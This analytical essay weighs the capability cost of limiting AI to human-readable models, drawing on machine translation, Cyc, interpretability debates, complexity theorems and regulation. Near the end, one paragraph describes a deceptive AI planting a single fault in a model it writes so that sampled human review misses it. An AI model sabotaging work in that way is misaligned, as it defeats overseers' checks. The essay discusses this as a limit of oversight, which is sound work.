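Early translation programs used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists had written. Around 1990, researchers at IBM built Candide, which learned to translate from the records of the Canadian parliament, kept in both French and English. Given a French sentence f, it looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is how likely e is as a piece of English, and the second is how likely f is as a French translation of e. For "le chat noir", the second factor may be the same for "the cat black" and "the black cat", but the first is much higher for "the black cat", so nobody has to write a rule about where English adjectives go.

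In a 1993 US government evaluation, Candide scored 0.58 out of 1 for fluency, against 0.54 for Systran, an established rule-based system. For preserving meaning, Candide scored 0.67 and Systran 0.74. A new statistical program with little hand-written grammar was already about as good as a system built on more than two decades of work on rules, though not clearly better.

According to *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, substantially outperform rule-based and mixed systems on translation. They are also less readable than Candide, which had far too many entries for a person to read but at least let them look up a single one, such as the probability that "chat" corresponds to "cat".

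Hand-written rules probably work less well here than trained models because language and perception depend on many weak clues. A speech recogniser has to weigh a blurred sound against the rest of the sentence, the topic and the speaker's accent, and its answer is often uncertain. A rule writer has to foresee how the clues will combine, while training sets the weight of each clue from examples.

One language model can now translate a lease, explain what it means for a tenant with a dog, and write a program that calculates the rent. No rule-based system comes close to this range. If the best hand-written system is both the older baseline and the best system the restriction allows, the restriction gives up 100% of the gain. The loss could be smaller if AI wrote much better rules than people did, but people would have to read those rules.

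In 2023, Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, still found ChatGPT failing to work out that Romeo dies in the play after stating that he kills himself. They suggested combining the two approaches by having a language model and a system like Cyc check each other. Using Cyc as the checker would not satisfy the restriction, because passing Cyc's check shows only that a claim is usually true, which is much weaker than a proof in Lean.

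### Byrnes's argument about where facts are stored

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that any very capable AI will contain something people can't read, however they build it. He was responding to a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky complained about AI made of billions of inscrutable numbers.

Byrnes starts from the ordinary fact that tires are usually black. A generally capable AI has to store this somewhere, so either people write it into the code or the system learns it. If people write it, they also have to write that there are many types of tire, that some aren't black, and that muddy ones don't look black, and then do the same for everything else in the world. The code becomes too long and complicated for anyone to grasp, and Byrnes cites Cyc as an example.

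If the system learns the fact, people only have to write the learning algorithm, which may be short and clear. But this was already true of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3 is the kind of system Yudkowsky was complaining about.

Storing the knowledge in another form doesn't help much. Byrnes imagines a causal graph with 175 billion arrows, in which a typical entry connects node 484280985 to node 687664334 with a weight of 0.034. He also doesn't think a much smaller system could hold enough knowledge. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word to cover everything the adult knows.

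The argument about hand-written facts is slightly too strong. Nobody has read all the laws of a large country, yet lawyers can find the ones that matter to a case. Similarly, someone could look up "tire" in Cyc and correct a mistake. But reading all 30 million statements once to check them, at 100 a day, would take about 1,200 person-years, more than half of what it took to build Cyc. By 2010 Cyc also had more than 20,000 contexts, some 50 levels deep, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to decide where a new statement belonged.

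People may misjudge how an AI will behave if they can read its goals but not its knowledge. Some people propose dividing the AI into a part that predicts the world and a part that states what to aim for, and checking only the second. A goal such as "be kind to people" is much shorter than a description of the world, but it has to refer to things in the learned part, whose concept of kindness may differ from ours in ways that matter. A false belief can also turn a harmless goal into strange behaviour. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might believe that it lives in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it does something bizarre. Current language models don't have this division anyway, since training mixes knowledge and decision-making in the same weights.

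Another reply is that a learner could store its concepts in a format people know. It might have a billion entries, but people would understand what an entry is and how the system uses it. A contributor to the forum discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* doubts that developers can achieve this without losing much capability or training efficiency, because gentle pressure towards a readable form leaves a network almost as messy as before, while strong pressure severely limits what it can do. The contributor estimates that useful levels of sparsity, which means forcing most of the connections in a network to zero, make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. They think there may be a workable middle setting that would let people study the network and learn something from it.

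### Labels and what they stand for

Even with a known format, people would still need to know what each entry refers to. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that logic and probability networks only look easier to read. He uses a diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram seem clear, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same network could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If someone replaced the labels with random strings, the model would give the same answers, but nobody could tell what it was about.

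Wentworth says interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, and labeling a node "tree" doesn't make that connection. People would have to test whether the node tracks trees, just as they would test a neuron that seems to detect them.

Some of the earlier evidence supports him. In one of the river hybrids, a parameter labeled "drainage time" had come to act as a forecast. Cyc had a similar problem with the word "statue". Its staff had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape, so Cyc inferred that a melted bronze statue was still a statue. A reader who saw the label would have assumed that the shape was part of the meaning.

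Byrnes thinks Wentworth makes an important point but that the title goes too far. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't read either. Probabilistic models look readable today because most have a handful of parts, but Byrnes expects one with the abilities of a general AI to have billions of unlabelled nodes that a computer inferred from data.

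Others in that debate pointed to game engines and epidemic simulators, which are too large for any one person to understand but consist of parts that people designed and can explain. They show what a team can write when it knows how the subject works, but not that a team could write down what an adult knows about leases, dogs and landlords.

Size therefore matters more than the choice between logic and networks. In a small model, people can test every label against the world.

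### Small readable programs for single tasks

Even if nobody can read a model of everything, a language model could write a short program for one task, and people could read the program before using it. Psychologists have tried this on how people and animals learn from rewards, a problem with good data. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs that predict choices, and kept those that predicted best. The programs beat the best hand-made models for all three species studied.

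Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, compared such programs with neural networks as well. In their human experiment, people repeatedly chose one of four keys and won between 1 and 100 points each time. A model's score is the typical probability it gave to the choice a person really made, calculated as a geometric mean. If it gave 50% to one choice and 32% to the next, it would score

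√(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.40, or 40%

The best-fitting programs scored 5.8 percentage points above the hand-made model, and the neural network scored 0.9 points above the programs. The programs therefore lost 13% (0.9 / 6.7) of the network's gain over the hand-made model. Across all five datasets, which also covered rats, flies and monkeys, the programs and networks did about equally well.

But the best-fitting programs were long and repetitive. By a standard measure of code complexity, they took about 13 times as much effort to understand as the hand-made models. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore had the language model simplify them, requiring the simplified programs to keep at least 90%, 75% or 50% of the best program's gain in score over the hand-made model. In the table, the losses for the simplified programs are estimates for the human data that assume each program kept exactly the minimum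 gain required.

| Program | Share of the network's gain lost | How well the researchers understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 13% | Too long and complex to read easily |
| Simplified, 90% floor | about 22% | Often not fully |
| Simplified, 75% floor | about 35% | Fully, with moderate effort |
| Simplified, 50% floor | about 57% | Readily |

In this case, a program that the researchers could fully understand lost at least a third of the gain, even though a language model could write any program. The researchers judged readability themselves, and other readers might find the programs harder to understand. Most of the simplest programs still predicted better than the hand-made models and were easier to understand.

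The researchers also learned from the programs. Standard models adjust an option's value slightly after each reward. The programs for human choices could instead replace the chosen key's value with its latest reward, while the other keys' values drifted towards the recent average. If people learn like this, a high reward on the last turn should make them repeat a choice, but high earlier rewards should make them switch, because those rewards raise the values of the other keys. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data. They treat the programs as hypotheses, because a program that predicts choices well may still not work the way a brain does.

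More of people's behaviour remains unexplained when the reasoning is harder. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which people infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The researchers gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce a particular person's mistake. They kept a program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly. After excluding mistakes that looked like slips, they found such programs for 49% of the rest. A brute-force search through more than 16 million one-line changes to the hand-written programs explained only about half as many mistakes as the language model did on the same puzzles.

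The programs that matched people's mistakes were often simpler than the correct one, as when a person always flipped a pattern instead of working out which way to turn it. But two programs could produce a typical mistake, so even a perfect match doesn't show which rule the person used. Half of the mistakes had no matching program, even though the puzzles use only small grids.

A language model could also write a new small model for each question. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) has language models translate sentences into probabilistic programs. Forerunners of this approach drew persistent criticism for their scale and scope. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that earlier work of this kind relied on text that spelled out everything relevant, and tests its own on-demand models against human reasoning.

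A tenant who asks whether a landlord is likely to object to a dog might then get a program with ten named facts and their probabilities, and could read all of it. But the language model chose those facts from everything it had learned, and reading the program doesn't reveal what the model left out. For a task that stays the same, such as predicting which key people press, the user can keep the program and discard the language model. The tenant's next question, however, will be about something else, so answering it will require the opaque model again.

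## Whether the loss grows as AI becomes more capable

As language models improve, they will write better small programs for questions like the tenant's, but they will also get better at answering such questions directly. Whether the restriction sacrifices more capability over time depends on which of these abilities improves faster, and on whether people measure the loss in points or as a share of the gain. Suppose opaque models gain 10 points a year over an old baseline, and restricted models reach each score two years later. After four years the opaque model has gained 40 points and the restricted one 20, so the restriction loses half the gain. After ten years they have gained 100 and 80, so it loses a fifth, though the gap is still 20 points. If restricted models instead improve at half the speed of opaque ones, the share lost stays at 50% while the gap keeps widening.

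The measured loss has grown in some areas and shrunk in others. The chess gap grew from about 90 to 250 Elo in three years, though nobody was still improving the hand-written evaluation, and the gap in rankings for tabular data more than doubled in little over a year. For river flow, a readable model built with the help of AI agents caught up with single neural networks after about seven years. Several researchers have looked for a general reason to expect the loss to grow or shrink.

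### Complex patterns need complex predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no short program can learn to predict every pattern up to a high level of complexity. The complexity of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

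For each predictor, the proof uses a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess. If the predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat, the program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every guess is wrong. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every short predictor fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself. Only a long predictor can succeed on all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

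The theorem sets a minimum length in bits for a predictor, whether or not those bits mean anything to people. In the debate that Byrnes's post started, one participant cited it as a reason to expect AI to become harder to interpret as it gets better. But it applies equally to a readable model with many fitted parameters, such as a river model with 35 named numbers for each of 10,000 basins. Legg describes a predictor that almost reaches the minimum length, made up of a short set of instructions and one enormous number, the count of programs up to length n that produce endless sequences. People can understand what that number stands for, even though nobody could calculate it for a large n.

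The theorem also assumes unlimited computing, and the sequences that require complex predictors take an extraordinarily long time to generate. One short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit some program can write within 2^n steps, by trying every program up to a certain length. After 100 digits, this search takes about 6 × 10^60 steps, so it is useless in practice. Real predictors have to avoid such searches, and one way is to store knowledge in advance. That is probably a better reason than the theorem to expect capable AI to be large, but the stored knowledge could still be readable.

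Legg also proved that above some level of complexity, perhaps around 1,000 bits, a given formal system can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to that level. This rules out proofs of very general ability, but not a proof that one controller keeps a power grid within its limits, which is the kind of guarantee Dalrymple wanted.

### Processes with no shortcut

Newton's laws can be used to calculate that a coin takes about two seconds to fall 20 metres, without tracking the coin on the way down. KMWorld's *AI's new type of knowledge* contrasts this with a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are just 256 such rules, but for some of them the only way to find out what a later row looks like is to apply the rule again and again. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram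 calls such a process computationally irreducible.

Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* treats irreducibility as a hard limit on what AI can do for science. His *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* connects it to how training works. In this account, training finds a computation that happens to work among an immense variety of possible computations, so people shouldn't expect a general explanation of what a trained network does. Requiring the computation to be explainable would exclude most of that variety.

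But irreducibility limits opaque models as well. If computing row 1,000 takes 1,000 steps, a neural network can't skip them. Wolfram trained one to predict the paths of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, and it did fairly well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones. When no shortcut exists, the best model is a simulator that applies the rule at every step. People can read the rule, so limiting AI to models they understand loses no capability in these cases, although they will have to run the simulator to learn what a change to the rule would do.

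The restriction reduces capability when a network can find a shortcut that people can't write down. Wolfram expects irreducible systems to contain pockets where prediction is possible, and regards existing science as a collection of the pockets people have found. AlphaFold 2 evidently found one in protein folding. A more capable AI would presumably find more, but we can't infer from irreducibility how many would fit into a formula or program that people could follow.

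### Where a simpler model has to differ

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies the same measure of complexity to explanations. Let f be an opaque model, g a simpler one meant to explain it, and K the length of a model's shortest program. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

where c is a fixed constant. The proof is short. If the two models agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g.

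A difference on one input may be harmless. Rao also gives a lower limit for the worst error, but this is only the smallest amount by which two outputs can differ. For a household's gas forecasts, the limit is 0.01 cubic metres if they are rounded to a hundredth of a cubic metre, and zero if they aren't rounded. The theorem doesn't show that a simple model will be badly wrong about something important, such as a rare kind of patient, although it could be.

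A simple model that differs from an opaque one may still be right about the world, because some of the opaque model's complexity may consist of mistakes. Xia's readable river model and the neural networks rarely give exactly the same flow, and in the US the readable model, run singly, was more accurate than the networks.

Rao obtains much larger errors for a function whose yes-or-no answers are random. An explanation less than about 18% as long as the full list of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. (Rao states this for nearly any explanation shorter than the list, but the proof doesn't cover longer ones than this.) A random function is a poor model of a useful AI, though, because a network couldn't learn one from examples either.

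The number of inputs is a more realistic difficulty. Rao approximates any smooth function by dividing the range of each input into steps and recording one output for every combination. With ten steps per input, three inputs require 1,000 entries and 20 inputs require 10^20. No person could read a table that long, but many functions can be described without one. For example, a weighted sum of 20 inputs has only 21 parameters.

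Real data also tend to vary in fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests. In Rao's example, 1,000 measurements vary in practice along only ten dimensions, so the table's size grows with the tenth power of the precision instead of the thousandth. Ten steps along each dimension would still give 10 billion entries. A short, readable model has to exploit some further regularity, and whether there is one depends on the subject.

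### The claim that valuable abilities are unexplainable

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that the valuable abilities of language models must be the ones that human-readable rules can't capture. Cheng argues that if a set of such rules described everything a language model does, it would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s and used if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Cheng reasons that no such set can exist, because expert systems are weaker than language models.

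The expert systems people built were weak, but this doesn't prove that every possible set of readable rules would be. If someone found readable rules that matched a language model, they would have an expert system as strong as the model. That would be new, but it would not contradict the record of weaker systems.

The conclusion would not follow even if a complete description were impossible, because some valuable abilities might still be explainable. Google's engineers can read the job-assignment rule that a language model found, and people soon simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These are products of an ability, not the ability itself, but a restriction that applies only to products would still let people use them.

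Cheng also uses Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, to explain why rules fail. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the last cut, which also depend on one another. Cheng argues that no number of rules could fully describe the skill, because all of these change continuously and together.

That may be true of if-then rules, but scientists can also write equations. People wrote the equations for ECMWF's physical model, in which the wind, temperature and humidity of nearly a billion cells all affect one another. Cheng counts mathematics among the discrete tools that can only approximate a continuous world, but an approximation can be good enough to use. The obstacle in Ding's case is that nobody knows the right equations.

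Cheng doubts that AI could supply the explanation. Cheng argues that a language model can't fully explain itself because, by Gödel's theorem, a sufficiently rich formal system can't prove every truth about itself. A larger model could be used instead, but Cheng objects that it would need an explanation of its own. But Gödel's theorem concerns proofs within a formal system, and a model could describe many useful parts of itself without proving everything about them. The larger model also wouldn't need explaining if it wrote a readable replacement for the smaller one, because people would then have to understand only the replacement.

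The argument fails as a proof, but there is still reason to expect a large loss of capability in language, because decades of work on hand-written rules produced nothing close to a language model.

### Structures that improve both accuracy and readability

The forum contributor who estimated that useful sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient also explained that this loss of efficiency should disappear if people discover how the subject is really organised and build that structure into the model. Forcing a model into a readable form hurts it only if the form doesn't suit the subject. With a suitable form, the computer has less to search for, and the model becomes more accurate as well as easier to read. The alignment tax is then negative, and developers would adopt the structure even if they had no concern for safety.

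Kepler's law fits this description, since its four symbols predicted orbits far outside the data better than much larger models did. The processes that Xia added to the river model also fit. Chess so far does not, because the hand-written terms never gave Stockfish's network useful inputs. People's ideas about what makes a good position evidently helped people but were not the structure the network needed.

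A developer of the sparse networks replied that the estimate was quite pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on making the method work and had hardly tried to make it efficient. The developer thought the method was unlikely ever to match ordinary training, but that the gap could be reduced a lot. In another reply, someone questioned how much insight would help, since the same effort spent on ordinary research would probably save more computing. Developers working toward a better structure also risk learning enough to build a much more capable system before they understand it well enough to control it.

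Stronger AI could help people find such structures. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out the rules of an environment and write them as a program. Earlier studies of such agents used simple, predictable environments with plenty of data and human guidance. In this study the environment is dangerous and partly random, and the agent explores it without guidance. This is closer to what a scientist does. But a simulated environment runs on a program, so a program that describes it must exist, whereas nobody knows whether a program short enough to read could describe a city.

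Ruthenis's plan for a readable model of the world depends on whether the loss grows as AI becomes more capable. In the discussion of *Research Agenda*, one commenter pointed out that some Python programs are hard to understand for reasons other than length, and that a terser program can be harder to follow. A search for the shortest description could therefore return one that people can't easily understand. Ruthenis replied that the hope rests partly on the universe being understandable, in which case such programs wouldn't come up.

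### A guess of four GPT generations

The same discussion contains a rare attempt to quantify the loss for general AI. Ruthenis had argued that a powerful world model can be readable because people can already read their own. A commenter objected that people can't explain how they ride a bicycle, that most have to practise for years to draw what they see, and that they speak grammatically long before anyone teaches them the rules. Ruthenis answered that people can still retrieve and reason with concepts such as "cat" and "tree", and that everything they consciously know, including all of science, is in this form.

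The commenter thought science was a misleading example. Scientists work together, so they can build only on steps they can explain to one another, but individual discoveries often depend on a sense of what is worth trying that the scientist can't put into words. A world model that people understood as well as their own would certainly teach them a lot, but it would have to compete with AI built in the usual way. The commenter guessed that the alignment tax would be about four GPTs, or four generations of OpenAI's language models. If people understood GPT-10's world model that well, the result would be about as useful as GPT-6. The commenter called this guess "wild" and made it "with huge uncertainty".

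One can convert this into computing or time, though only roughly. The developer of sparse networks treated one generation as about a hundredfold increase in computing. Four generations would then be

100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 100 million times as much computing

GPT-5 came out in 2025, four generations after GPT-1 in 2018, so the lag would be about seven years at the past rate. Version numbers are partly marketing, and later generations may be closer together than earlier ones.

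The guess covers only GPT-10, so it doesn't imply that the loss will grow. If the lag stayed at four generations, the restricted system would eventually reach any level the opaque one had reached. The commenter gave no calculation, and nobody has built a readable world model to compare with a language model, so the number is useful mainly as one person's view that the loss would be large but finite.

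### How much people can read

Rao's argument about regulation refers to a limit on the complexity people can understand, but Rao never gives it a value. Reading time offers a way to estimate one:

largest model people can check = readers × days × statements per day ÷ readings per statement

If each reader checks 100 statements a day, the rate used earlier, a team of 100 would need a working year of 200 days to check a million statements twice. If 30% of the statements change every year, 30 of the 100 readers will always be busy checking revisions.

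One person would read 100,000 statements in five years, or 10 million bits, assuming 100 bits per statement. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 2.8 trillion bits, 280,000 times as many. Some of those bits are surely redundant, but compression would have to remove nearly all of them before one person could read the rest in five years.

A more capable AI can write a longer model, but it doesn't by itself give people more time to read it. This is the most convincing reason to expect the loss to grow in subjects where accuracy keeps improving with length. If halving the error takes ten times as many statements, the team of 100 would have to grow to 1,000 people to halve its error once and to 10,000 to halve it again, while the opaque model would need only more computing. In a subject like planetary orbits, where the error stops falling after four symbols, reading time doesn't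 limit accuracy.

AI could also reduce the amount people have to read, much as a proof checker lets them skip reading a formal proof. If an AI could prove that a large part of a model always conserves water, or never recommends more than a certain dose, people could read those guarantees instead of that part, though they would still have to decide which guarantees matter.

Good organisation can also greatly reduce how much of a model people have to read. Ruthenis observes in *Research Agenda* that people don't store every idea separately. They can imagine a triangular lightbulb because they know "triangular" and "lightbulb". Similarly, people could read the parts of a well-built model and work out combinations when they need them, provided the parts don't behave differently in combination.

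An AI could also explain each part, which might double or triple the reading speed. But a fluent explanation could make people confident without making them right. An experimenter could test this by giving people random parts of a model, with and without the AI's explanations, and timing how long they take to be able to predict the effect of a given change. Someone other than the AI would have to choose the changes. The experiment would replace the assumed 100 statements a day with a measured figure.

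Reading only a sample is much faster, but it offers little protection against sabotage. If people check 3,000 random statements and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are faulty. A model with 10 million statements could still contain up to 10,000 faults. That may be acceptable for a weather forecast. But if a deceptive AI wrote the model, a single planted fault could be enough to sabotage it, and the sample would almost certainly miss that fault.

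### Who would accept the loss

A company that restricts itself bears the whole loss of capability, while much of the extra safety benefits other people. As an invented example, suppose a water company's control system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and a system that people understand would lower this to 0.2%. That would reduce expected damage by $8 million a year. If the understandable system performs worse and so wastes $3 million a year, society still gains $5 million a year from it. But if the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, it would save $0.8 million a year by switching and lose $3 million, so it keeps the opaque system.

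Full liability would reverse the company's decision, but it would work less well for disasters too large for the company to pay for, which are the main concern behind the safety proposals. A developer of general AI would also lose more by limiting itself to models that people understand. One forum commenter argued that, leaving aside the risk to human survival, a developer gains far more from a little extra opaque capability than from making its systems easier to interpret, at least until AI research is fully automated.

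How much a lag matters depends on what rivals do with the time. The seven-year lag in river forecasting did little harm to the people who use forecasts, since they have no opponent who could exploit an old model's weaknesses. In prediction from tables, the strongest version of May 2026's TabPFN-3 should beat the leader from late October on only about one table in five. A bank using the older model might hardly notice the difference, but a trading firm using it against a competitor with the newer one would probably lose money.

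OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within the same month, so a laboratory that spent a year making its search program readable would have found the problem already solved. If the restriction covered only the product, the laboratory could have used the same opaque search and published just as soon. The pace of 2026 therefore makes the stricter reading of the restriction, which also covers the search program, a far greater handicap than the looser one.

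Fast progress could also shorten the lag. Ruthenis expects that once the theory behind a readable world model is precise enough, AI systems that are superhuman only in mathematics could do years of the remaining work in almost no time. Opaque models have since solved famous open problems, so they seem to have the mathematical ability, but the plan still needs a precise statement of what to solve.

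### Law and narrow uses

A law can remove the disadvantage within a country by applying the restriction to every competitor. Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted capability, explanations people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators would have to limit capability, tolerate some error, or accept systems people can't understand. Rao suspects that existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act, overlook this. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

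This difficulty arises when a law permits an opaque model and then requires a simple, faithful explanation of it. A law that requires a readable model from the start avoids the difficulty because there is no opaque model to explain. The loss is then in accuracy, which regulators can measure before they decide. Rao expects accurate explanations to become intractable for financial data with many variables, but the additive model nearly matched the best opaque one on TabArena's credit tables, so requiring a readable model for loans like these would lose little accuracy.

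Regulators could also ask only for an explanation of each decision. Rao shows that a model's behaviour close to one case can be much simpler than its behaviour overall. A rejected borrower could learn that an extra $5,000 of income would have changed the result. Such an explanation helps the borrower, but it doesn't let anyone check the whole model for a dangerous pattern before the bank uses it.

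Restricting only certain uses of AI reduces the loss of capability further and leaves people a manageable amount to read. A readable model of one dam needs to cover water, gates and weather, and a small team could check it in a few weeks. The dam's operators could keep using the model even if opaque systems became vastly better at everything else, as long as it remained good enough to run the dam safely.

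This doesn't work against an opponent who ignores the law. A hospital can't make its attackers use only readable AI, and a government can't easily verify that a rival has no opaque model on a secret computer. Formally verified software would still protect against some attacks, but finding new ones before the enemy does depends on how capable each side is, so the defender would probably need the strongest AI available.

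Cheng would allow opaque AI but restrict what it can reach. Cheng points out that nuclear security depends on locks, guards and the agreement of several people, and that no country relies on its soldiers' good character alone. A company could similarly deny an AI access to the internet, to payments or to physical equipment. This also sacrifices some capability, but the company can still ask the AI anything. These restrictions don't answer Yudkowsky's objection about harmful plans, because people would carry out those plans themselves.
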